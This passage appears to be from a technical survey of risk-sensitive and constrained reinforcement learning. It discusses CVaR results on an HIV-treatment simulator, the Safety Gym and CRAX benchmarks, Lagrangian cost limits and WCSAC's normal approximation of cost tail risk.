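The hazard is less artificial in a medical simulator that tracks six concentrations of cells and viruses in a patient's blood. The agent sets the doses of two drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days. The reward rises as the amount of virus falls, and larger doses reduce the reward to account for side effects. At each of the 50 steps, the effectiveness of each drug varies randomly around its usual value, with a standard deviation of 15%.

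Rigter and colleagues used the simulator to test 1R2R, their offline method. It trains several neural networks to predict the patient's next state and generates practice data from their predictions. For each simulated step, it draws ten possible next states, ranks them by predicted value and picks one of the lower-ranked ones. At a level of 0.7, for example, it picks at random from the lowest seven.

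The small effect of this choice compounds at every step, so over 50 steps the method could make an unlucky treatment history up to (1/0.7)^50, or about 56 million, times as likely as it really is. Half of each training batch is unaltered records, which reduces the effect. The ten states differ partly because the networks make different predictions, so 1R2R avoids unfamiliar treatments as well as unpredictable ones. A good score therefore doesn't show which kind of caution helped.

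The first version of the study, from 2022, measured CVaR at 0.02. It ran 500 episodes at each of the last ten training iterations, so each tail contained ten episodes, and repeated this for ten seeds. A score of 0 represents the average return of a random policy, and 100 represents that of an expert.

| Agent | Mean | CVaR at 0.02 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1R2R | 73.5 | 43.7 |
| RAMBO, risk-neutral | 73.2 | 42.0 |
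| TD3BC, risk-neutral | 70.2 | 19.1 |
| CODAC, trained for CVaR | 58.7 | 9.1 |
| O-RAAC, trained for CVaR | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| SAC, risk-neutral, with online practice | 100.0 | 38.4 |

Average return is a poor guide to performance in the worst episodes here. TD3BC's mean was within 4 points of 1R2R's, but its CVaR was less than half as high. SAC had by far the best mean but still did worse than 1R2R in its worst episodes. A doctor might reasonably choose 1R2R over SAC despite the lower mean, which makes this a more informative test than a running task where the same agent does best on both measures.

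The evidence that 1R2R's risk aversion helps is weak, because RAMBO came within 1.7 points of 1R2R without optimising any measure of risk in the returns. RAMBO trains on pessimistic predictions from its learned model, which may protect against very low returns almost as well.

Removing the risk aversion from 1R2R lowered its CVaR to 33.9, with a standard deviation of 17.9 across seeds. Eight runs at 42.4 and two at zero would give exactly these figures and would also fit the change in the mean. The main benefit of risk aversion may therefore have been preventing failed training, as in Rigter and colleagues' later tests with CVaR at 0.1.

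In 2025, Moghimi and Ku returned to the simulator and trained agents directly in it, using an objective that was 40% mean and 60% CVaR at 0.1. TD3-MC, which applies this objective to the whole return, reached a CVaR of 53.8 and a mean of 100.3. DSAC-iMC, which applies it at each step, reached a CVaR of 30.8 and a mean of 87.9. The gap in CVaR is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

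But the two agents also use different base algorithms. AC-MC has the same static objective as TD3-MC and scored only 16.2, below the 27.7 of plain DSAC, which ignores risk. The base algorithm evidently matters at least as much as the way an agent handles risk. Comparing agents that share a base algorithm gives much smaller gains:

| Base algorithm | Training | Risk measure applied to | Change in mean | Change in CVaR at 0.1 |
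|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| AC | online | whole return | +6.9 | +5.5 |
| DSAC | online | each step | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| AWAC | offline | whole return | +6.2 | +6.8 |
| TD3BC | offline | whole return | +4.2 | +6.4 |

Moghimi and Ku also report substantial gains over plain TD3 on both measures. The mean rose along with the tail in every comparison, so better learning could account for most of the improvement, as on the penalised running tasks. The offline gain for TD3BC is the most suggestive of tail control. Its CVaR rose from 37.3 to 43.7, about 2 points more than its mean did, and its scores varied little between seeds.

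### Counting harm separately from reward

The HIV reward combines the patient's viral load and side effects into one number. A treatment that controls the virus but causes severe side effects can therefore have the same return as one that does neither. CVaR can't distinguish between them because it is calculated only from total returns.

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2019, keeps the two apart. Simulated robots earn reward for tasks such as reaching a goal, and a separate cost records unsafe events such as entering a hazardous area. The agent has to solve

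$$\max_\pi V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d,$$

where V is the expected total reward, C is the expected total cost and d is a limit set by the designer.

Suppose one robot earns 3,000 points and spends 100 steps in a hazard, while another earns 2,500 and never enters it. If the reward function deducts one point per hazardous step, the first robot still scores higher, 2,900 to 2,500. If the task instead sets a separate limit of 25 hazardous steps, the first robot fails however many points it earns. A separate limit would also make it harder to overlook violations by Fukazawa and colleagues' RADAC agent, which sometimes got higher returns while breaking the speed limit slightly more often.

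Many algorithms still combine return and cost during training. They maximise V − λ(C − d), where V is the expected return, C is the expected cost and d is the cost limit. They raise the weight λ while the cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below. The designer chooses an acceptable amount of harm, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that achieves it. The constraint doesn't reward reducing the cost below the limit, so if the limit is 25, a robot with a cost of 24 satisfies it as fully as one with a cost of zero.

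Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji and colleagues, extended this approach in 2023 and includes speed limits for running robots. CRAX, which Tomilin and colleagues introduced in 2026, runs such tasks on graphics processors, and agents train up to 200 times faster than in comparable suites. It has eight tasks, each with three difficulty levels. In one, a spider-like robot has to keep certain legs off the ground, with one more leg to hold up at each level. Other violations include colliding with an obstacle, going too fast, rising too high and leaving a permitted area.

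Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safety methods with ordinary PPO, which ignores the costs. One method subtracts the costs from the reward, and others adjust λ automatically. Another adds the remaining safety budget to the observation, much like Bäuerle and Ott's running total. No method was best across all the tasks, and learning to act safely from camera images remained largely unsolved.

One study counts a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25, and reports the percentage of tasks in which each method meets this standard. That percentage doesn't measure how often individual episodes exceed the limit. A robot with a cost of zero in half of its episodes and 48 in the rest counts as safe because its average is 24. The study also tracks violations during training, which matter if the robot has to learn in the real world.

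### A constraint on the tail of the cost

A limit on average cost is especially poor at catching rare disasters. Suppose a robot has no cost in 98% of episodes and gets stuck in a hazard for 1,000 steps in the other 2%. Its average cost is 20, so it passes, while a robot that brushes a hazard for 26 steps in every episode fails.

Yang and colleagues' worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), from 2021, addresses this by limiting the CVaR of the cost. High costs are bad, so the relevant tail is now the upper one, and CVaR at 0.1 is the average over the most costly tenth of episodes. For the robot that gets stuck, it is 200, far above 25. For the other robot it is 26. WCSAC was developed for Safety Gym tasks and extends SAC with a second critic that predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the future cost. It then treats the cost as normally distributed, which gives

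$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \approx \mu + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma,$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution.

This shortcut works well when the cost is the sum of many small violations, but poorly when it comes from one rare, large violation. The stuck robot's cost has a standard deviation of 140. At a level of 0.1, the formula overestimates the risk, giving 266 when the true CVaR is 200. At 0.01, it gives 393 when the true CVaR is 1,000. The formula therefore starts to underestimate the risk as the designer asks for protection against rarer events. A critic that predicts quantiles of the cost doesn't assume normality, but its training data must still include enough of the rare episodes.

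### Hazards that return in every batch

Most of the hazards in these tasks are common enough that an agent meets them many times during training. A guard appears in 20% of maze episodes, an emergency brake in 3.9% of drives and a surge of requests in 1.4% of server episodes. The HIV drugs vary at every step. Even before CeSoR makes emergency brakes more common, about 16 drives in a batch of 400 include one, and full training covers 200,000 drives. The agent learns to leave a safe distance after thousands of these encounters, and it restarts with an undamaged car after each one.

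The cost limits in CRAX allow even more frequent violations. If each step above the speed limit has a cost of 1 and the cost limit is 25, a policy can speed for 24 steps in every episode and still count as safe. This is a sensible way to study repeated minor violations. But for a robot that could injure someone the first time it hits them, the designer would need a limit close to zero and far more test episodes.

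CRAX could run a test of 30,000 episodes with little computation compared with training. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, the test takes 30 million steps, or 6% of the 500 million that Tomilin and colleagues used to train each agent. They tested each policy on only 128 episodes.

Running more test episodes still reveals only the harms that the designer thought to count. In the spider task, the robot incurs a cost when the wrong leg touches the ground. If it keeps that leg off the ground by repeatedly slamming its body into the floor, its recorded cost stays at zero unless the designer also defined a cost for the impact.
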